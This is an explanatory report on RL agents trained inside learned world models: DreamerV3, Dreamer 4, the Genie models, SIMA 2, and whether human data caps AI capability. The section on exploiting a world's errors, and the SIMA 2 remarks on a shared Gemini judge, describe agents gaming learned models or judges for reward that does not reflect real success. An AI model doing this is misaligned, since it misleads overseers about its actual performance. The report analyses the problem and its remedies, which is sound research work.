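Suppose a *Minecraft* agent is standing near a tree and gets a reward of 1 for the first log it collects. The imagined sequence below has only three actions to keep the arithmetic short, and its rewards and value estimates are invented for this example.

| Step | Imagined action | Predicted reward | Value estimate v | Return R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to the tree | 0 | 2.0 | 2.73 |
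| 2 | Hit the trunk | 0 | 2.2 | 2.77 |
| 3 | Hit it again and get a log | 1 | 2.5 | 2.79 |
| End | None | None | 1.8 | 1.80 |

The value estimates exceed 1 because a log leads to further rewards, for planks and tools. The sequence stops before any of those arrive, so the value function has to stand in for everything that would come later. DreamerV3 works backwards from the end, mixing predicted rewards with value estimates:

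Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

The discount factor γ is 0.997, and λ, which is 0.95, sets how much the calculation relies on the rest of the imagined sequence as opposed to the next value estimate. (The published equation has vₜ in place of vₜ₊₁, but the usual definition of this return takes the value of the next situation.) At the end, R is simply the value estimate, 1.8. The earlier returns are:

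- R₃ = 1 + 0.997 × 1.8 = 2.79
- R₂ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 2.79) = 2.77
- R₁ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95 × 2.77) = 2.73

Training then moves the value function's estimate for the first situation from 2.0 towards 2.73. It also makes walking to the tree more likely, because the return was 0.73 higher than expected. Had the agent imagined turning away from the tree and got a return of 1.6, training would have made turning away less likely. The policy's loss is

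L = −Σ [ (Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. S is the width of the range that most returns fall into, so if that range spans 3 points, the surprise of 0.73 is divided by S and counts as 0.24. H, the entropy, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Including it with the small weight η = 0.0003 slightly encourages the policy to keep trying different actions.

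### One set of settings for 150 tasks

RL algorithms usually need an expert to retune them for each new kind of problem, partly because rewards come in such different sizes. One game may award points by the thousand and another one at a time. Dividing by S is one of DreamerV3's remedies. Another is to represent rewards and returns on a compressed scale,

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91.

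Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes, without changing these settings. It matched or beat most of the specialised algorithms and did better in every domain than PPO, a widely used general algorithm. On DMLab, a suite of 3D mazes and similar tasks, it scored higher after 100 million steps than two earlier agents had after a billion. EfficientZero, a more complicated algorithm, scored higher than DreamerV3 on one test of learning from two hours of Atari play.

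DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task but trained a new agent for each one. The paper leaves training a single world model across many domains to future research. DreamerV3 is therefore a general learning method that produces specialised agents, whereas the XLand agents could attempt an unfamiliar game without further training.

DreamerV3 also improves predictably with size. Researchers trained six versions, from 12 million to 400 million weights, on a DMLab task and on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. More training on each recorded step also helped. By contrast, AdA's largest network had trained poorly when it started from random weights.

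The world model may explain part of this difference. A reward is a single number and often zero, while every observation gives the model thousands of details to predict. When the researchers stopped either source from influencing the model's internal representations, they found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstructing observations and relatively little on reward.

### Diamonds from the agent's own play

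To get a diamond, a *Minecraft* player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. Every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated landscape. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to do this.

DreamerV3 learned from rewards, without demonstrations of how to make anything. It received a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Its reward also fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each heart it regained.

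The researchers trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond. The first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, according to the project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. None of the three other algorithms the researchers ran, including PPO, found one.

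Even at the end of training, only 0.4% of episodes succeeded, according to an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer's average score was 9.1, so a typical episode got about as far as the furnace or the first iron. The best of the other algorithms averaged 7.1.

People had also made the game easier. The agent received a list of everything it was carrying as well as a small image, and it could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a grid with a mouse. The most important change was faster digging. In the normal game, breaking a block of wood can require holding down a button for 400 consecutive steps. An untrained agent picks at random among 25 actions, so its chance of doing this is (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Hafner and colleagues note that the behaviour is impossible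 to discover "without priors of how humans use computers", and made blocks break within a few steps.

The twelve rewards also gave the agent a lot of guidance. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a discount factor of 0.997 means planning over about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of *Minecraft*. At that discount, a diamond 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing. The agent could reach the diamond because people had placed a reward at each stage along the way, although it still had to work out how to earn each reward and how many of each item it would need.

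DreamerV3 relied on a human-designed world and reward function to learn to collect diamonds. But its world model, policy and value function learned only from the agent's own experience.

### Newer agents that train in imagination

Other researchers have since improved on parts of this method. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on Craftax-classic, another two-dimensional survival game. After a million steps, it earned 69.7% of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players.

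Several groups have questioned whether a world model needs to reconstruct images, since many details in an image don't matter to the task. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict the encoder's output at the next step instead. Their agent matched or beat DreamerV3 on a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Dreamer-CDP, which the Zenke Lab (2026) announced in a post titled *New paper*, uses a similar idea and matches Dreamer on Crafter. DreamerV3 depended on reconstructing pixels, but these results suggest that the benefit comes from prediction more broadly.

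Two other projects address weaknesses in imagined practice. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) teaches agents to recognise when an imagined step is unreliable. One test changes the maze an agent was trained in by opening a sealed door or repainting the walls. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to improve the memory of DreamerV3 and two related models by continuing to train them while they are in use.

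### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3's fourth step, returning to the environment, is hard to carry out with a robot because a half-trained policy might make it fall over and break. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set out to train an agent entirely from existing recordings. They also wanted a world model that could handle more varied scenes than DreamerV3's small recurrent network could. Their agent, Dreamer 4, has about 2 billion weights, ten times as many as the DreamerV3 agent that played *Minecraft*.

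The recordings came from OpenAI, which had paid people to play *Minecraft* for an earlier project called VPT (Video PreTraining). They contain 2,541 hours of video, every mouse movement and key press, and notes of events such as crafting a tool. Training on them had three phases.

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learned to predict the videos. A component called the tokenizer compresses each frame from about 690,000 numbers to about 8,000. It learned to do this by reconstructing frames with up to 90% of each image hidden. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict the next compressed frame from the preceding frames and actions.

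The transformer generates a frame by starting with random noise and cleaning it up. In training, the system mixes a real compressed frame z₁ with noise z₀,

z̃ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean frame. The transformer receives this mixture and produces ẑ₁, its estimate of the clean frame. The basic loss is the squared error, ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖². Each frame in a sequence gets its own noise level, so the transformer learns to use clear past frames to work out a noisy new one.

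Ordinary models of this kind take 64 or more small steps to remove the noise from each frame, which is far too slow for an agent to practice in. Dreamer 4 also learns to take larger steps. If two steps of one eighth take a noisy frame to a certain point, the transformer learns to reach the same point in one step of a quarter. This method, called shortcut forcing, lets Dreamer 4 produce each frame in four steps and run slightly faster than the game itself on a single processor.

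A person tested the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and rowing a boat. The model simulated 14 of them correctly, while the best earlier *Minecraft* model simulated five. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. Hafner told TalkRL that a player who spends half a minute in a house will find a different landscape outside.

The second phase added a policy and a reward predictor. For each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, the policy learned to predict what the human players did next. This training gives Dreamer 4 a human imitation prior.

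Only the third phase used RL. Dreamer 4 took moments from the recordings as starting points, imagined how they might continue, and scored the results with its reward predictor. The policy's loss was

L = ½ · (average of ln π for worse actions) − ½ · (average of ln π for better actions) + 0.3 · KL[π ‖ πhuman]

"Better" and "worse" are relative to the value function's estimate. Reducing the first two terms makes better actions more likely and worse ones less likely. πhuman is a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase, so the last term penalises Dreamer 4 for acting differently from the players.

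This penalty depends heavily on how often the human players chose an action. Suppose RL has raised the probability of one of two possible actions to 50%. If the players chose it 40% of the time, the penalty is only 0.006. If they chose it 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.48, about 80 times larger. Dreamer 4 can therefore refine common human behaviour easily, but the penalty strongly discourages actions that people rarely took.

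### Diamonds from recordings of people

The researchers then let Dreamer 4 play the real game for the first time, in 1,000 episodes of up to an hour each. It used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, so getting a diamond in 20 minutes takes about 24,000 actions. A fixed list of instructions, such as "mine ten logs" and then "make planks", guided it through the stages.

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of the episodes, or seven times. No agent had done this before without practising in the game. Hafner and colleagues compared it with four agents that only imitated people:

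| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from random weights | 53.8% | 26.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 46.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation starting from the world model | 89.4% | 62.9% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Full Dreamer 4, with RL | 90.1% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

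The comparison with VPT is not entirely fair, because VPT had no list of instructions to follow, though it learned from 270,000 hours of web video, over 100 times as much as Dreamer 4. An imitation agent that the Dreamer 4 researchers trained from random weights succeeded at the stone pickaxe 53.8% of the time with instructions and 8.8% without them. VPT also found diamonds after a further 194,000 hours of RL in the game itself.

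Outsiders have reproduced only parts of this work, so the evidence that the agent can learn to get diamonds in *Minecraft* from offline data still comes from DeepMind's own experiment. *Building World Model from Scratch*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the system, notes that DeepMind did not release the code. *OpenDreamer* (2026), a blog post by the company Noqta, describes an open copy of the world model that appeared in July 2026 but does not yet include the agent. *Dreamer-MC* also offers a *Minecraft* world model without an agent. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* has completed all three phases, but so far only for a simulated task of catching a ball in a cup.

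### How much did imitation contribute?

At 0.4% and 0.7%, the two agents' success rates are close, but they come from very different tests.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Practice in the real game | 100 million steps | None |
| Recorded human actions | None | Copied, then used to restrain RL |
| Controls | 25 actions, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
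| Digging | Sped up | Normal speed |
| Guidance | A reward for each of twelve items | Rewards for 20 tasks and a list of instructions |
| Episode length | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 used the harder controls, but it had human examples to help with them. It didn't need faster digging because the people in its recordings held the button down all the time. On TalkRL, Hafner called the new approach "the opposite" of the old one because it used only external data from humans.

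Before RL began, Dreamer 4 already made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes, and RL raised this by less than one percentage point. RL helped more with later items in the chain. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. All seven diamonds came from the agent trained with RL. That is a small number, but it is unlikely to be luck. If the version without RL had also had a 0.7% chance of getting a diamond in each episode, its chance of getting none in 1,000 episodes would have been only about 0.1%.

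The early successes also depended on learning to predict the *Minecraft* videos, not just on imitation. An agent trained from random weights to copy the same players almost never made an iron pickaxe, while one that had first learned to predict the videos made one in 16.9% of episodes. The second agent also did better than one that started from Gemma 3, a Google model with far more pretraining on text and images. Predicting the videos evidently taught the network a lot about how to play the game, though people did most of what the videos showed.

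Every one of these agents that did RL in the world model had first learned to copy people, so the figures show what RL added to the human prior but not how well it would have done alone. It would probably have done badly. A policy that begins at random has the same trouble with digging inside an accurate model as it has in the game. It would also soon reach situations that the recordings don't cover, where the model's predictions are guesses.

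Hafner gave TalkRL an example that arose despite the restraint. Players make a pickaxe by combining sticks with a suitable material, such as stone or iron. In imagination, the agent tried other kinds of rock that the real game doesn't accept, and the world model predicted that it would get a pickaxe. No player had ever tried this, so the recordings didn't show that it would fail.

In unpublished experiments, the researchers let Dreamer 4 play the real game for a few rounds and added the results to its training data. They could then make the penalty for departing from human behaviour much weaker. This suggests that Dreamer 4 depends on people partly because it is normally not allowed to practise in the real game.

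Dreamer 4's world model could also learn from far fewer recorded actions. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues kept all the videos but supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of them. By one measure of image accuracy, this closed 85% of the gap between a model trained with no recorded actions and one trained with all of them, and by another it closed the whole gap. When the researchers supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, the model could still predict the effects of actions in two other regions, full of lava and black towers, that it had seen only in unlabelled video. A world model could therefore learn most of what it knows from ordinary web video, but the policy would still need either recorded actions to copy or its own practice.

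## Can generated worlds such as Genie's replace hand-built simulators?

Google DeepMind's Genie models offer far more variety than XLand, where every world came from a program that people had written. They are world models trained on video, and can turn a picture or written description into a scene that a person or agent can move around in. So far these scenes are too short and unreliable to replace simulators such as XLand. The best-known agent trained in them, SIMA 2, began as a language model, so its results are weak evidence about agents trained from scratch.

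### How video becomes a playable world

DreamerV3's world model learned from recordings that included the agent's actions. Web video usually lacks them, so it shows a character jumping but not which button the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a world model without recorded actions, using 30,000 hours of internet gameplay video from two-dimensional platform games. Their system has three parts.

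The first is a tokenizer, which compresses the video. It divides each 160-by-90-pixel frame into small patches and represents them with codes from a list of 1,024. It learns by rebuilding the video from the codes.

The second part, the latent action model, works out what the player did. Its encoder E receives the frames so far and the next frame, and has to sum up the change as one of only eight codes, a. Its decoder D receives the earlier frames and that code, and has to predict the next frame:

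aₜ = E(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the difference between the prediction x̂ₜ₊₁ and the real frame xₜ₊₁. A choice among eight codes carries three bits, far too few to describe a picture. The encoder therefore does best by using the code for whatever the decoder can't guess from the earlier frames. A moving platform will probably continue on its path, but a character at the edge of a gap may jump, wait or turn back. Over millions of clips, one code comes to mean something like "jump" and another "move right", although nobody labelled the actions.

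The dynamics model is the third and largest part, with 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion weights. It learns to predict the compressed next frame from the compressed past frames and the latent actions.

To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame, the tokenizer turns it back into pixels, and the person picks again. The player doesn't know at first what the numbers do, but Bruce and colleagues found that each number's effect stayed the same from one image to another. They compare learning the numbers to learning the buttons on a new controller.

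They also measured how much the actions mattered. They regenerated real clips twice, once with the actions that the model had inferred and once with random actions, and compared both versions with the original:

Δ = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match, x̂ is the frame produced with the inferred actions, and x̂′ is the frame produced with random ones. If Δ is zero, the actions make no difference. Δ was 1.91 when the latent action model worked from raw pixels and 1.33 when it worked from compressed frames, so compression probably discards some information about movement.

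Genie 1 was poorly suited to training agents because its memory covered 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, and it generated about one frame per second.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 moved to three-dimensional worlds with keyboard and mouse controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) outline its design in *Genie 2* without disclosing the network's size, its training videos, or how they obtained the accompanying actions. An autoencoder compresses the frames, and a transformer generates each new frame from the action and the previous frames by removing noise, much as Dreamer 4 does. The worlds could last up to a minute, though most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds.

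Genie 3 can create a world from a written prompt alone. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the world runs in real time at 24 frames a second and 720p, and stays largely consistent for a few minutes. The model's memory of what a place looked like lasts up to about a minute. The user can type in changes, such as a storm or a new character. The announcement explains that Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, but it doesn't give the model's architecture, size or training data. Genie 1 is therefore the only version whose method outsiders can examine in detail.

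Google DeepMind lists several limits of Genie 3. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions. Users can trigger events such as a storm by typing a prompt, but these aren't necessarily the agent's own actions. Genie 3 also has trouble simulating several independent agents in one world. It can't reproduce real places exactly, and writing in its worlds is often legible only if the prompt included it.

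Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the newest version in *Genie 4* in October 2026. It adds sound and more natural human movement, and it relies on Gemini, Google's family of language models. A Gemini model breaks a complicated prompt into steps and monitors the scene to make sure they happen as planned, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026).

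Duration is still a problem for Genie 4. Gangwar reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Both figures are lower than the few minutes claimed for Genie 3. According to the same page, objects can still drift or change, and interactions among several agents remain difficult. The future applications listed there include worlds where agents can learn new skills.

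### What an agent needs from a world

A generated scene may satisfy a viewer if it looks right, but an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, so it needs three things that a viewer can often do without.

An agent trained from scratch needs correct physics when it does something unusual. The XLand agent could turn a slab into a ramp because XLand's program calculates collisions for any arrangement of objects. A model trained on video predicts outcomes from what people usually do on camera, which rarely includes throwing slabs at ledges. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) tries to reduce this problem for robots. It presents examples in which its world model receives faulty sequences of robot movements and correctly shows most of them failing. The examples don't provide a measured error rate, but they do test the kind of accuracy an agent needs.

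Training an agent from scratch requires a reward. XLand's program tracks the position of every sphere, so it can check whether a goal has been met. Genie 3 produces images and, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out, has no information about the agent's goal, so something else has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded.

Finally, an agent needs a world that stays consistent for as long as its task takes. Genie worlds don't last long enough for a long task such as getting a diamond in *Minecraft*, and even short tasks can go wrong. If an agent in Genie 3 hides a key, explores for 90 seconds and comes back, the key may be gone, because the model's visual memory goes back only about a minute. Training would then teach the agent that hiding things is pointless.

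Speed also matters, because a world that runs only in real time would need a great many copies running at once to give an agent the 850 years of practice that each final XLand agent had.

### How agents exploit a world's errors

RL makes these errors worse because it searches for them. For any behaviour a, the return that a learned world predicts is

Ĝ(a) = G(a) + e(a)

where G is the return the agent would get in reality and e is the model's error. Training in the learned world raises Ĝ, and it can do this by finding behaviour that really works or behaviour for which e is large.

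Suppose a robot could pick up a cup in three ways, with these invented success rates:

| Grip | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| By the handle | 60% | 62% |
| Around the body | 50% | 49% |
| With one finger on the rim | 5% | 80% |

The model predicts both ordinary grips almost perfectly but gets the third wrong, because none of its recordings show anyone trying it. RL will still settle on the third grip, and the robot's success rate will appear to rise to 80% while it actually falls to 5%. Dreamer 4 made a similar mistake when it predicted that pickaxes could be crafted from unsuitable rock.

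Researchers have seen the same thing with robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports several training runs in which policies partly collapsed into movements that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the learned world. Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. The paper also warns that if a policy keeps exploiting the model's errors, its real success rate can fall while its score in the model keeps rising. A learned world can therefore be useful despite serious errors, but the agent's score inside it is poor evidence of how useful it is.

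One remedy is to detect the errors. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a model that scores how hallucinated each imagined sequence seems, so that unreliable sequences have less influence on the policy. Another is to correct the world model with real experience. *GroundedDream* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot on tasks such as stacking cups and inserting test tubes. RL inside the corrected model raised the robot's average success rate by 20 percentage points over imitation alone, compared with 8 points for RL inside the uncorrected model.

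Other projects have measured whether practice in a generated world helps on a real robot. *WoVR* (2026) trained policies entirely in a learned world, then tried each task 30 times on real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested four tasks, including one with a laptop and one with a cup. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed generated experience with practice on the real robot.

| Project | Comparison | Change in average real-world success |
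|---|---|---|
| *GroundedDream* | Same policy before RL | Up 20.0 points |
| *WoVR* | Same policy before RL | Up 22.3 points |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Same policy before RL | From 43.4% to 75.1% |
| *WorldSample* | RL on the robot without generated experience | From 56% to 82% |

These are large gains, and they show that skills learned in a generated world can work outside it. But the robots had all learned from human demonstrations first, so RL started from a reasonable policy. The world models were also specialised. *WorldSample* found that its general video model did poorly on the robot's tasks until the researchers adapted it, and *GroundedDream* needed 80 recordings of the real robot. None of these projects used Genie, so they are only indirect evidence about what skills an agent could learn in a Genie world and transfer to reality.

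### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports the fullest test of an agent in Genie's worlds. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is from Google DeepMind and follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, could handle only short commands such as "Go to the campfire". SIMA 2 can plan several steps, answer questions about what it sees and follow a sketch.

SIMA 2 can do this because its network is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. The network receives recent screen frames, the user's instruction, and its own earlier reasoning and replies. Some of the text it outputs is private reasoning or a reply to the user, and a program converts the rest into key presses and mouse movements. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red one and went there.

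Training began with imitation. Most of the data came from people playing games while their screen, keyboard and mouse were recorded. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Because human players don't normally write down their thoughts, Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The researchers also mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve the network's general abilities.

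SIMA 2 then trained with RL in the same games, receiving a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about its surroundings. People had suggested most of the tasks, and the researchers removed those that a person couldn't finish in time.

In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. The researchers also tested it in two games kept out of its training. In *Minecraft*, it succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 succeeded at two. It also did much better than SIMA 1 in *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village. People new to these games succeeded on 19% of a selection of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of the *ASKA* tasks. *ASKA* is the better test of unfamiliar situations, because it came out only in 2024, whereas Gemini could have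 learned about *Minecraft* from the large amount written about it online.

Gemini's knowledge alone wasn't enough to play well. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. SIMA 2 learned about the world largely from human text and how to use a keyboard and mouse largely from human play. Training on gameplay also lowered its score on a mathematics test by 15.4% relative to the original Gemini model, and its score on a science test by 19.5%.

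### Gemini as teacher and judge

After this training, SIMA 2 could improve without new demonstrations. The loop has four steps:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current scene and proposes a task that SIMA 2 can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the task-setting model can concentrate on skills that are still weak.

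Gemini supplies the reward that generated worlds lack. XLand's filter chose tasks by measuring the agent's results, whereas Gemini can also draw on human ideas about which tasks make sense.

The researchers first tried the loop in *ASKA* with a fixed list of tasks. At first, SIMA 2 got successful scores on fewer than a quarter of them, but it eventually scored above 50 on all of them, and its average rose above that of experienced players. The researchers then let Gemini choose the tasks. After this training, when people guided the improved agent through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

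In the Genie 3 experiment, the researchers trained SIMA 2 in city scenes and tested it in natural landscapes. The tasks mostly involved finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Training in some generated worlds therefore helped it in others that looked very different.

The same Gemini judge supplied both the reward and the scores, so some of the improvement could reflect behaviour that the judge rates highly but that doesn't complete the task. Genie 3's errors could add to this problem. In *ASKA*, the game's rules determine whether the agent can build the shelter, which provides an independent check. The Genie experiment had no such check and measured success only in other Genie worlds.

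SIMA 2 had all five kinds of human input, including recorded actions and a pretrained language model. It also talks like an assistant. When it saw a distant campfire in *ASKA*, it said, "I'll go check it out." Its self-improvement used no new human demonstrations, but practice in Genie 3 could not make it a persona-free agent, because RL was refining a network that already contained Gemini's personas and the habits of human players.

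The paper argues that SIMA 2 can cope with new places because it was pretrained, whereas earlier agents trained from scratch were "brittle." The studies it cites for this brittleness date from 2017, before XLand. DeepMind's later agents adapted to new games, but only within one simple kind of world, and none faced anything as varied as *ASKA*. It is not yet known whether an agent with random weights could learn in Genie 3. Its early actions would be close to random, and it might never reach the lollipop.

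### Does human video pass on human habits?

An agent starting from random weights in a world learned from human video would still have to learn how to behave from reward. In Genie 1, the encoder that inferred the players' actions is not used after training, and a new player or the agent chooses each action. If reward favours walking backwards everywhere, the agent can learn to do that even if nobody in the videos did.

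Human habits can still enter an agent's training through the world model's mistakes. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe one of Genie 2's failures this way: "The character prefers parkour over snowboarding." The simulated body does something other than what the scene calls for, probably because running and jumping are so common in the training videos. In such a world, an agent's controls would tend to produce familiar human or video-game behaviour, and unusual plans might fail for no physical reason. This would narrow the range of behaviour the agent could learn, but would not give it a general tendency to act as people do.

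The same technology can also pass a demonstrator's habits directly to a policy. Bruce and colleagues used Genie's latent action model to label videos of an expert playing *CoinRun*, a platform game, and trained a policy to predict the expert's next latent action. With only 200 examples linking latent actions to the game's real controls, the policy did as well as one trained on the expert's recorded actions. A developer could do the same with ordinary videos of people, which would give the policy a human imitation prior.

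Simulated people are a third possible source of influence. Genie 4 can generate characters that speak, and Gemini helps plan what happens around them. An agent that needed their help would have to learn how people respond to requests, threats or lies. It could learn this the same way it learns that ice is slippery, as facts it can use to get reward. It might also copy a character when copying led to reward, as AdA did when it watched an expert's first attempt.

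Developers could avoid most of this influence by using video that doesn't come from people. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) rebuilt Genie's design and trained it on an artificial agent's exploration, and *PlayWorld* learned its model from a robot's undirected play. But an artificial agent needs somewhere to explore, usually a simulator that people have built. A robot can explore the real world instead, though only slowly and where it can safely go. Human video is attractive because it covers much more than either source.

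## Is human data a ceiling on what AI can learn?

Human text and video cover far more than any simulator, but they contain only what people have already done or thought of. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data limits how capable AI can become, and that agents will pass this limit by learning mainly from their own experience. The evidence so far supports such a limit for AI that only imitates people, at least in games. But language models first trained on human text have gone on to prove theorems that no text contained, so starting from human data does not seem to prevent discovery.

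### The argument for experience

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. They give no figures for either claim. They add that any fixed method of producing artificial data will also fall behind as the learner improves. Self-play avoids this problem because AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was.

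Their second premise is that imitation cannot exceed its source. A network that learns to copy people is trained to reduce

L = −Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is what a person did in situation sₜ. This loss is lowest when the network gives each action the same probability as people do, so a perfect imitator would perform about as well as the people it copied. RL instead raises the expected return, which doesn't depend on what a person would have done.

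Silver and Sutton extend this premise to rewards. If an expert scores an agent's ideas before anyone has tried them, the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people enjoyed a cake rather than whether a chef liked the recipe. They argue that learning to reason from humans is limiting in a similar way. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world.

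The second premise is too strong, because a model can learn from many people at once. Suppose three doctors are choosing between two diagnoses. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that picks one of their answers at random is also right 70% of the time, but one that always gives the majority answer is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. A language model can also combine facts from several fields when no single person has mastered them all. Unlike voting, this can sometimes produce an answer that none of the people it learned from would give.

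The third premise is that experience can take AI further than human data can. Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more through RL, with a program checking the proofs. Their other example is DeepSeek's work on training language models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Both systems began with human data, so they support learning *mainly* from experience, which is all that Silver and Sutton predict. They also suggest that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning.

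Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier RL agents never progressed from simulations with a precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. They propose that agents learn continuously from real events for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could track a person's sleep and heart rate to find out which advice worked. But real experience is slow. Even an AI-designed drug needs trials that can't finish overnight, and Silver and Sutton think such delays could slow AI's improvement of itself. The delays also put any agent trained without human data at a disadvantage, since it would have to repeat centuries of experiments whose results are already in libraries.

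### What AlphaGo's successors showed

The game of Go provides the best historical evidence. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before improving through RL, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported its matches against two earlier versions in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017):

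| Opponent | Opponent's training | AlphaGo Zero's training time | AlphaGo Zero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then RL | 3 days | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master, a stronger version | Human games, then RL | 40 days | Won 89–11 |

These scores don't isolate the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. In a cleaner comparison in the same paper, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

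Imitation alone therefore did worse than experience alone. But the matches are poor evidence that learning from human data still hurts performance after RL. AlphaGo Master also learned from human games, and it won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

Go also suits an agent that learns from scratch, because even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win. *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build armies over thousands of steps, suits such an agent less well. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which made it better than about 84% of ranked players. After RL, it was better than 99.8%. Human data gave the agent a useful start, and RL took it far beyond the average player it had copied.

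### Ineffable Intelligence

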